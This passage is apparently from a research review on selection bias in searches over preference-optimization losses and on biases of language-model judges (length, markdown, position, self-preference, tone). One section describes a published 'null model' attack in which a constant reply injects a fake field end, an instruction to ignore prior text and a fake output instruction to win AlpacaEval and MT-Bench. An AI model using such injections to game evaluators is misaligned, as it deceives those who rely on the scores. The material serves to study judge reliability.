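Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, demonstrated this with a simple classifier whose settings a program tuned automatically. They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 points each from a known distribution, so they could calculate the true error as well as the estimated one. The program adjusted the settings to lower the cross-validation error, which comes from repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. That error fell throughout.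 The true error also fell at first, but it began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps as the program continued to fit chance patterns in the particular sample.

Cawley and Talbot concluded that a selection score needs low variance at least as much as it needs to be unbiased. A judge that took exactly one point off every answer would be badly biased but would still rank the losses correctly. Random errors of a tenth of a point would leave the average right but scramble the top of the ranking. They found that overfitting the selection score often had effects as large as the differences between the learning algorithms that researchers were comparing. This is also a concern for preference losses, whose differences are small.

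Their program could make many fine adjustments to numerical settings, whereas GPT-4 proposed whole formulas and saw only one average per proposal, not the questions, answers or individual grades. GPT-4 could certainly base its next idea on noise, as it did when half a grade point led it to PADLL, but a hundred averages give it little information about which formula would suit these 80 questions in particular.

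### Measured inflation in loops that rewrite instructions

No published test has measured the winner's curse in a search over preference losses. The closest measurements are in Hu and Tang's *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), where a language model rewrites its own instructions instead of a loss. In each round, the model gets the current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. A program scores each version on a small selection set of questions, and the best one replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. After 20 rounds the loop has tried up to 80 candidates, close to the number in the DiscoPOP search. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K).

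Each task also had 600 questions that the loops never used for selection. The inflation is the selection score minus the score on these held-out questions. The DiscoPOP calculations could only estimate it.

Their model of the selection step extends the one above. The measured gain of candidate k over the current instruction is

Δₖ + c + ηₖ

where Δₖ is the true gain, ηₖ is the candidate's own error and c is an error that all four candidates share, because the program compares them with the same instruction on the same questions. If σ² is the variance of Δₖ + ηₖ and h is the share of it that comes from true differences, the measured gain of the best candidate exceeds its true gain on average by

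(1 − h) × σ × κ, plus the average of c

With equal candidates, h is zero and the first part reduces to κ times the noise. On fresh questions c averages zero, but in any single comparison it shifts every gain up or down by the same amount. In the DiscoPOP search, this shift comes from DPO's score. If DPO's run scored 0.06 too high by luck, as the average of the DPO-like runs would suggest, then every lead in the table is 0.06 too small, and the ranking of the discovered losses would not reveal the error.

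Keeping only candidates that beat the current best also inflates the measured gain. Hu and Tang consider a candidate whose true effect is negative and as large as one standard deviation of the noise. If it passes, its measured gain is on average 1.53 standard deviations too high. In the DiscoPOP search, with noise of 0.10, a loss that is truly 0.1 worse than DPO would beat DPO's true level in 16% of runs. A hundred such losses would therefore produce about 16 apparent improvements, with an average gain of about 0.05.

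To test the model, Hu and Tang ran some loops in which they also scored every candidate on the held-out questions. After the first round, 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. They then split the 600 questions into a small set for choosing the best candidate of each round and a larger set for checking it. With 16 questions for choosing, the winner's true advantage over its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. The model predicted these fractions, and those for larger choosing sets, with an average error of 0.064. Replacing the model's normal distribution with the actual distribution of effects cut the error to 0.034. The normal version overestimated the true share of the advantage in settings where a few rewrites were disastrous, and it probably errs in the same direction on the DiscoPOP log.

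The main experiment followed a plan that they wrote down before the runs began, with eight runs for each combination of model, task and selection-set size. The entries below are in percentage points of accuracy:

| Model size and task | Inflation with 16 questions | With 64 | With 256 | True gain with 16 | With 64 | With 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
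| 7 billion, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, loops with 16 questions raised their score on those questions by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell slightly. On TREC, though, the loops made large real gains even with 16 questions, and larger ones with 256.

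The model's formulas apply only to fresh questions, so in these loops they cover just the changes accepted in the first round. For those changes, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 questions, and the observed average was 9.1, although predictions for individual settings were off by several points. Later changes overstated their gains by less than the model would suggest. Hu and Tang think this may be because a new candidate has to be clearly better to replace an instruction that was accepted through luck, unless the candidate is just as lucky. The current instruction's score still becomes more inflated over the rounds, and the risk of keeping a lucky instruction also grows.

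They found the same optimism in two established prompt optimizers. GEPA builds up a pool of rewritten instructions and returns the one with the best validation score. MIPROv2 starts from a fixed set of candidate instructions and searches among them. The first GEPA comparison gave every run the same budget of 1,000 evaluations:

| Optimizer and task | Reported gain, 16 questions | True gain | Reported gain, 256 questions | True gain |
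|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's true gains hardly depended on the size of the validation set. A small set made each candidate cheap to score, so GEPA could try many more of them for the same budget, which seems to have made up for the poorer choices. Its reports of progress suffered much more than its results. When GEPA started from an instruction that was already good, 16 questions gave a reported gain of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, and the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. (These figures concern the scores GEPA uses to choose. The paper that introduced GEPA reported results on separate test sets.)

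The sizes of these effects do not carry over from instructions to losses. A rewritten instruction often changed accuracy by ten points or more, while the best discovered losses are within a tenth of a grade point of DPO. The instruction experiments also involved no judge, because a program marked each answer right or wrong. The mechanism does carry over, since it requires only noisy scores and picking the highest. The observation that most proposals are harmful once the starting point is decent also carries over, and it fits a log in which 13 of 14 scored losses were below DPO.

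The problem is harder for losses than for the instructions in Hu and Tang's loops. Each instruction had a single fixed set of answers, so nearly all of the noise came from the choice of questions. Scores for a preference loss also vary with the training run, the sampled answers and the grades. The noise estimates of 0.055 to 0.16 cover only this additional variation, since every model answered the same 80 questions. Training each loss ten times and averaging the scores would remove most of it, but a loss that happened to suit those 80 questions would keep its advantage.

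### Estimating a gain after the search

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that an honest figure for what a search achieved should describe the whole procedure. That figure is how well the candidates the search returns do on new questions, on average, which is different from the score of the one candidate that happened to win.

Their method, SIREN, starts once the search has produced its final shortlist. It takes a pool of questions that the search did not use and splits it in half at random. It uses the scores on one half to give each candidate a weight, then calculates the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half. It does this for ten random splits and averages the results. The confidence interval accounts for each question's effect on both the final score and the weights. An ordinary interval around the winner's score leaves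 out the effect on the weights, because it is calculated as if the winner had been chosen in advance.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on mathematics and law questions with eleven open-weight models and two prompt-tuning methods. Reporting the best candidate's score on the whole pool overstated performance by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points on average. In 67 of 176 cases, it also led to the wrong conclusion about whether the tuned prompt beat the default one, compared with nine cases for SIREN.

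These figures make the winner's curse look larger than it was. The reference value is for SIREN's rule, which spreads weight over the whole shortlist. With the experiment's settings, a candidate that scores five percentage points higher gets only about 5% more weight, so the reference is close to the shortlist's plain average. A candidate that really is the best should beat that average, and that difference is not an error. The same tables allow a cleaner estimate, because Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that picks a single winner on half the questions and scores it on the other half. Winner-based reporting came out 0.7 to 0.9 points above that method. Most of this smaller gap is probably the winner's curse, and a little of it arises because choosing on only half the questions gives a slightly worse winner.

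An error of under one point would be small next to a gain of ten, but it could reverse the conclusion for the many tuned prompts in the study that were nearly level with the default. The discovered losses are in a similar position. With the individual grades for the seven listed losses, anyone could choose a winner on 40 of the MT-Bench questions and score it on the other 40. This would expose a loss that had merely suited some of the questions, but not a lucky training run, because each loss has only one trained model, whose strengths would show up in both halves. The search also used all 80 questions to produce the shortlist, which violates SIREN's requirement of a separate pool.

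### Test sets that survived heavy reuse

There is good evidence that reusing a test set can be fairly harmless. For years, researchers tuned image classifiers against the same public test images, which could have inflated the reported gains through the winner's curse. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two of the most heavily used benchmarks, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and by 11 to 14 on the other. But the models kept nearly the same order, and a gain on the old images came with an even larger gain on the new ones. If years of selection had produced the old gains, the newer and better models should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

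In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site where contestants repeatedly submit predictions and follow a public ranking. The final result depends on a separate part of the data, on which contestants get no feedback. The public and final scores mostly agreed, with little sign of substantial overfitting.

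These results are a fair objection to any claim that selection must ruin a benchmark, but they also fit the formula. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images. If exactly one of two classifiers is right on 10% of them, the random choice of images shifts the gap between their accuracies by about 0.14 percentage points. With 80 questions, the shift would be 3.5 points, 25 times as much. κ grows so slowly with the number of attempts that 10,000 attempts on the large test would still produce far less inflation than a handful on the small one. The image classifiers also differed in accuracy by many points, so the noise was small relative to the real differences. By contrast, the top losses in the DiscoPOP search are separated by hundredths of a grade point.

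The reuse studies make it less likely that adaptation to the test questions inflated the DiscoPOP results. Contestants who submitted many entries and saw a score after each one seldom overfit the test set by much, and GPT-4 had only about a hundred attempts, spread over several separate conversations. Luck in single training runs is a more plausible source of inflation. The classifier studies do not address that kind of luck, because they tested the same trained models on new images without retraining them.

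## What language-model judges reward besides quality

If a judge gives longer answers higher grades, a loss that lengthens answers will get a higher fitness score in every run, not just by chance in some runs.

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 and two other judges for several such biases in 2023, when they introduced MT-Bench. Tests of newer judges show that some biases have shrunk and others have not. In nearly all of these tests, the judge compares two answers, whereas in MT-Bench it grades one answer at a time. The tests therefore show which features can sway a judge, but not by how many points each feature changes a grade.

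### Length

A judge has a length bias, or verbosity bias, if it favours longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23, and GPT-4 failed on two.

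In ordinary data, length bias is harder to separate from good judgement because people also tend to prefer longer answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports a set of human-labelled comparisons in which people chose the longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4 and 78% for Llama 3 70B.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, avoided this problem by building pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. In 50 pairs, one answer expands the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. In other pairs, the content is the same but only one answer uses markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and bullet points. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the judge always picks the longer or formatted answer.

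| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude's −0.12 comes from a net difference of six verdicts out of 50, so it may not be a real preference for brevity. All five judges could tell padding from substance to some extent. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, they chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

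By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench's human-labelled comparisons. The correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, including the Llama and Gemini models that did badly in Soumik's test. They suggest that length bias has fallen sharply since 2023, but they used only one judging prompt and caution against generalizing.

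Those correlations look too small. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that answer length in the MT-Bench data correlates strongly with win rate, for human raters as well as for GPT-4. The 21 judges agree with the human raters on most votes, so even an unbiased judge's verdicts should correlate with length. Perhaps the calculation pooled both answer orders in a way that cancelled the effect. Soumik's pairs are few, but they isolate length and suggest that the bias now depends heavily on the judge.

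### How length control works

In the regression behind AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to the opponent's as

logistic(M + L × tanh(d/s) + D)

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). M is the tested model's strength relative to the opponent. The length difference between the two answers is d, and s is its standard deviation across instructions. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from growing further. L sets how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model, and D adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction.

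Once the judge has given its verdicts, the calculation has two steps:

1. The regression finds the values of M, L and the model's sensitivity to difficulty that best reproduce the judge's verdicts. The difficulty of each instruction comes from an earlier fit across all the models on the leaderboard.
2. The program sets d to zero everywhere, recalculates each probability from M and D alone, and averages the results.

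Suppose M is −0.4, L is 0.8, and there are only two instructions, with D equal to 0 and −0.5. On both, the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than its opponent's, so the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61. The predicted chances of winning are 55% and 43%, for an average of 49%. Without the length term, they are 40% and 29%, for an average of 35%. Length therefore accounts for about 14 percentage points of the model's nearly even win rate.

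Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to answer either concisely or in detail. The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%, so some of the effect remained. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

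The correction can also remove too much. If a model's longer answers are better because they cover more, the regression may attribute some of that quality to length. Someone could also exploit the correction by cutting a model's weak answers to a few characters, so that its losses appear to be due to brevity. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of L, which lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

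That penalty can weaken the length correction. If a loss made every answer longer by about the same amount, the regression could hardly distinguish L from M, and the penalty would make it attribute most of the gain to M. The corrected win rate would then still include much of the gain from length. MT-Bench has no length correction, so nothing in the DiscoPOP search's fitness score offsets a length bias in the judge.

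### Formatting and style

Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred markdown to plain prose with the same content. Headings and lists can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges and 53% for the fifth, GPT-4o. This human comparison was small, but the gap for the most biased judges is large. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict lowered the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

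Style control extends the length regression. Dubois and colleagues point out that the regression can include a term for any measurable feature, such as the difference in the number of headings, list items or bold phrases. The program fits these style terms together with the others and then sets the style terms to zero. In the example above, suppose that 0.3 of the tested model's strength comes from its formatting. M then drops from −0.4 to −0.7, and the chance of winning on the first instruction falls from 40% to 33%. Style control works only for features that somebody has thought to count, and some features, such as a friendly opening sentence, are harder to count than bullet points.

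LLMBar, a set of answer pairs, contains hard cases in which the more attractive answer is the worse one. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on these cases. The judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is below chance, while always picking the shorter answer would have agreed 79.9% of the time. The judges could usually pick the better answer in LLMBar's easy cases, where their median accuracy was 89%. A small classifier trained on their internal activations reached 84.6% on the hard cases, and 68.6% after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features. So the judges had at least some of the information they needed, even when their verdicts were wrong.

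The judges in that study include some very small models. Soumik's five judges each got 67% to 84% of 200 sampled LLMBar pairs right, so stronger judges are probably harder to mislead, though far from immune.

### Answer position

A judge has a position bias if its verdict depends on the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each MT-Bench question with GPT-3.5 and had each judge compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and favoured the first answer in 30%. Claude v1 was consistent in only 23.8% of cases.

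This bias seems to have shrunk. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers to MT-Bench questions, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs. But many of those pairs came from models of very different strength, which makes them easier to judge than those in the 2023 test, so the improvement is probably smaller than it appears. The bias also still varies between judges. The share of verdicts for the first answer was within 0.2 percentage points of 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but off by 8.3 points for GPT-5.4 and by 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen gave nearly identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, so repeating the judgments would not have exposed its bias.

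Soumik found almost no position bias, but with pairs of identical answers, which Zheng and colleagues' judges had already handled correctly in 2023.

Position bias matters little for the DiscoPOP results, because MT-Bench involves no comparison and AlpacaEval randomizes the order, which turns the bias into noise.

### Text from the judge itself or its relatives

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did. The figure for Claude v1 was about 25%, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to establish a bias, partly because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

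Dubois and colleagues found that Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 13 points higher with Mistral Large as the judge than with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Three other models' win rates were also 4 to 10 points higher with Mistral Large as the judge, so self-preference explains only part of the difference. Both judges ranked the models in the same order. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still finds self-preference in judges that grade answers about images, and Soumik cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues in which self-preference was not strongly correlated with a judge's capability.

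In a search over losses, the judge grades models that learned from its preferences, or from those of a related model, rather than its own text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting bias in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained a separate student model on each set of answers, and used the same three models to judge the students against one another.

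Their leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as the judge. Suppose a student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher is the judge and 40% when the other student's teacher is. The average is 50%, and the teacher's figure is 20% above it. The score is the mean of this excess over the two students. For Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it depended on how the judges were related to the teachers and on the training method:

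| Judge's relation to the teacher | Training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the judge's answers | Fine-tuning | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same model series | Fine-tuning | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | Fine-tuning | 2.8% |
| Same model | DPO on pairs ranked by the teacher | 5.2% |

Leakage also depends on the models. The leakage score was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama. Perhaps those two judges reward similar things, so each favours the other's student about as much as its own.

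The DPO experiment is the closest to the DiscoPOP search, where GPT-4 both ranked the training pairs and graded the results. The 5.2% score is modest but could still matter when the leading losses are nearly tied. Li, Sun and colleagues tested only DPO, so the experiment does not show whether some preference losses pass on more of the teacher's preferences than others.

This bias seems to come largely from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting had a similar effect. For the Llama and Gemini students, the drop was smaller, from 18.8% to about 14.5%. The bias is not simply self-recognition, because the judges were no better than chance at recognizing their own students' answers.

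Li, Sun and colleagues also tried to reduce the judge's bias. Changing its instructions did not help, but adjusting its scores using a separate calibration set cut their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

### Tone

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists as a known bias the preference for confident, authoritative answers even when their content is wrong, but gives no figure for its size. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes a related authority bias, in which references to authoritative sources sway the verdict.

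*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of tone, though not of confidence specifically. It altered a strong model's answers in one respect at a time and recorded how much of its original score the model lost. The model lost 96% when its answers were sarcastic, 63% when they were very concise, 13% when one important fact was changed, and 8% when they were repetitive and bland. A 13% loss may be reasonable, since one wrong fact need not ruin a long answer, but a penalty seven times as large for sarcasm is harder to defend.

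They also asked judges to rate style, correctness, safety and other qualities separately before giving an overall verdict. Across models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.73 with safety. The style correlation may overstate how much style influenced the verdict, because each judge gave all its ratings in one reply and its general impression of an answer could have shaped its style rating.

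Confidence alone does not earn an answer a high score. Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted replies that contained only praise for their own accuracy and clarity, with no answer to the question. With GPT-4 as the judge, these replies had win rates below 1%.

### A constant reply that beat every model

Zheng, Pang and colleagues had more success with "null models", programs that give the same reply to every instruction. AlpacaEval's judge receives a prompt with the instruction and the two answers in labelled fields. The null model's reply contains text that appears to end its own field, a direction to ignore what came before, and a fake instruction to output nothing, followed by two empty answers. GPT-4, the judge, then compares the empty answers, tends to pick the first, and gives the label that belongs to the null model. The trick works whether the null model's reply is placed first or second.

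This reply had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. Its uncorrected win rate was only 59.5%, and length control raised it because the reply is short. Random search was then used to tune a nonsense prefix for the reply on ten public instructions that were not part of the test. The prefix raised the length-controlled rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. A version for MT-Bench scored 9.55 on the first turn, compared with 8.96 for the best verified model.

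A simple defence, filtering out improbable text, did not catch the reply that scored 76.8%. Keeping the judge's exact prompt secret also failed, at least with Llama 3 8B as the judge. A string tuned on reworded prompts still had a win rate of 92.1% with the real prompt.

A model trained with a preference loss is unlikely to produce such a reply by accident, because ordinary training pairs contain nothing like it. But the result shows that a judge can give an excellent grade to a worthless answer, and that a search guided by the judge's responses can find one.

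### Agreement with people, and its limits

Despite these biases, judges often agree with people. GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, excluding ties, and the rate was the same when Zheng and colleagues had it grade answers one at a time, as in the DiscoPOP search. They also showed raters GPT-4's explanation when the two disagreed. Raters found GPT-4's verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own in 34%.

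Newer judges do not agree with the MT-Bench raters any more often. Norman and colleagues report 79% to 85% for their 21 judges. That is about as often as the raters agreed with one another, so there may be little room for improvement. (Norman and colleagues warn that 85% corresponds to only about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That comparison seems to mix two measures. Without ties, 85% would give a kappa of about 0.7, while 0.48 fits agreement of about 65% with ties counted, close to GPT-4's 66% in 2023.)

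Newer judges are much better at recognizing correct answers. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right, kappa was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The strongest argument for judges is AlpacaEval's rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, which was measured on 38 models that differ widely in quality. Suppose a judge's score equals true quality plus a bias that varies from model to model independently of quality. If we treat 0.98 as an ordinary correlation, the standard deviation of the bias is about a fifth that of quality. If quality varies only a tenth as much among the models in a search over losses, and the bias varies as before, the correlation falls to 0.44.

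The bias may well vary less in such a search, because the models share a starting point and training pairs. But losses differ in how far they move a model from its reference, which can change the length and style of its answers even with the same data.

Zheng and colleagues trained one version of Vicuna 7B on about 3,000 selected conversations and another on a far larger collection. GPT-4 gave the two nearly the same grade on MT-Bench, 5.95 and 6.00, but they scored 37.3 and 47.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The small data set was enough to teach the style that GPT-4 rewards.

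Feuer and colleagues provide the most relevant comparison, because their models differ in the preference loss. They combined 19 existing tests with known answers into SOS-Bench, which measures knowledge, instruction following and safety, and compared the results with win rates from a GPT-4 judge on Arena-Hard-Auto. The losses include ORPO, which doesn't use a reference model, and R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO:

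| Loss | Judge's score | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 4.4 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 |

The judge's ranking of the five losses is almost the reverse of their rankings on knowledge and instruction following, with a rank correlation of −0.9 for each. IPO has the best score from the judge and the best safety score, but the worst results on knowledge and instruction following.

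Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and the differences in instruction following are within the margin of error. The data are also not entirely consistent, since another table in the same paper gives the model without preference training a judge's score of 9.2. A conflict with SOS-Bench does not prove that the judge is wrong about what people want, since human votes on Chatbot Arena also correlate only moderately (0.65 to 0.68) with two large benchmarks that use known answers. SOS-Bench does not measure whether an answer is clear or pleasant to read, so some of the judge's preference for IPO may reflect improvements that people would notice.

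## How a loss function can exploit a judge

A preference loss has no access to the judge, the grades or the text of the answers. It can exploit a judge's biases only by training a model to write answers that the judge overrates.

GPT-4, which wrote the losses in the DiscoPOP search, received only average grades, so it could not detect, for example, that longer answers scored better. Its code could not measure length directly either, because it receives the total log probability of each answer but not the number of tokens (the words or word pieces that a model writes one at a time). Long answers have lower total log probabilities, however, so a loss could use the total as a rough proxy for length. It could give extra weight to pairs whose preferred answer is improbable under the reference model, most of which would have long preferred answers. None of the seven listed losses does this. PFL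 comes closest, because it gives more weight to pairs where the trained model assigns the preferred answer the lower total log probability.

An exploit in this search would probably be accidental. A loss would happen to produce answers the judge scores highly, and the search would keep the loss for that score. This would most plausibly happen through length and style. A loss that keeps updating the model on pairs it already ranks correctly can move the model further from its reference. As it does, the model's answers tend to get longer and to exaggerate the style of the preferred answers, and many judges give higher grades for both. There is evidence for each step, but none is certain to happen.

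### How hard a loss keeps pushing

The strength of the push on a pair is β times the downward slope of f at βρ. Here is that slope for β = 0.05. A negative number means that training pushes the pair back towards the rejected answer:

| ρ | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge (SLiC) | Squared (IPO) | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | −0.78 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
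| 40 | 0.12 | 0 | −2 | 0.14 |
| 80 | 0.02 | 0 | −6 | 0.02 |

The change from row to row matters more than the overall size of a column, which the optimizer largely cancels. Between ρ = 10 and ρ = 40, DPO's push falls by 68% and DiscoPOP's by 78%, so DiscoPOP is not unusually persistent on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

Its first row is much stranger, because the DiscoPOP loss rises as ρ rises between ρ = −2.4 and ρ = 1.4. Every pair starts training at ρ = 0, so the loss at first pushes every pair the wrong way, toward lower ρ. Most pairs evidently get past this range. When Lu and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews, 92% of the training pairs ended up above this range and 1.35% ended up inside it.

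PFL is an extreme case in the other direction and should move its model less than the other losses do. Its code leaves out β, so its hinge term stops pushing ρ up at ρ = 1, while an ordinary hinge loss with β = 0.05 continues to ρ = 20. *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (2025) deliberately builds in a limit with a loss that is lowest at βρ = 1 and pulls back only weakly beyond that.

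A loss that keeps pushing a model towards the preferred answer after the model already favours it may be serving the real goal rather than exploiting a judge. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) searched for losses by training a simulated four-legged robot to walk without using one of its legs. They scored each candidate loss by the robot's true reward, not with a language-model judge. The best losses kept pushing, sometimes harder than before, after the robot already favoured the better of two recorded walks. But losses of this kind did poorly at training language models. Alfano and colleagues suspect over-optimization, because a preference data set covers only a tiny part of what a language model can write.

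### Why ρ favours long answers

The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so ρ is a sum too. Suppose training raises the log probability of every token in the preferred answer by 0.05 and leaves the rejected answer alone:

- With 100 tokens, ρ = 100 × 0.05 = 5, and the logistic loss falls from 0.693 to 0.576.
- With 300 tokens, ρ = 300 × 0.05 = 15, and the logistic loss falls from 0.693 to 0.387.

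The change per token is the same, but the loss falls 2.6 times as far for the long answer. Long rejected answers have the opposite effect, since lowering the probability of each of their tokens also raises ρ. The sum therefore favours length only if the preferred answers tend to be longer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that DPO's gradient encourages verbosity in that case.

Length-normalized losses replace the sum with an average per token, which is 0.05 for both answers in the example. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, does this to DPO and sets β to 5. For a 100-token answer, that is equivalent to ordinary DPO with β = 0.05. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also remove the reference model. Their loss is

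log(1 + exp(γ − β × [log π(A)/|A| − log π(B)/|B|]))

where |A| and |B| are the answers' lengths in tokens, and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should lead.

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with this loss and with a version that does not divide by length. The undivided version led to long, repetitive answers:

| AlpacaEval 2.0 or MT-Bench result | With division by length | Without |
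|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 21.5% | 11.9% |
| Raw win rate | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 Turbo | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

The raw win rate also fell, so AlpacaEval's judge did not reward this kind of length. The last row is more worrying for the DiscoPOP search, which also used GPT-4 to grade MT-Bench answers. GPT-4 gave both models the same score, and did so again in a second experiment with a stronger starting model. If the score doesn't reflect a fault this large, a loss may not need to fool the judge. Meng and colleagues blame the identical scores on MT-Bench having few questions and grading answers one at a time.

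Length normalization does not guarantee short answers. On AlpacaEval, models trained with SimPO gave answers up to 26% longer than models trained with DPO, and no loss that Meng and colleagues compared produced the longest or the shortest answers in every setting. DPO's reference model partly corrects for length. Long answers have low total log-probabilities under both the trained model and the reference model, so subtracting one total from the other removes much of the effect of length.

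### How training amplifies length and style

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, were the first to study length growth under DPO. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 against 75.7 tokens in dialogue, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries). Yet the trained models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and longer still with smaller values of β.

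In one dialogue run, the answers grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first tenth of the first pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same point. Length and distance from the reference model then kept rising, but the win rate did not improve further.

Park and colleagues traced this growth to answers unlike those in the training data. The training data slightly favored longer answers, and on those answers DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), depended little on length. On answers that the trained models wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in this reward.

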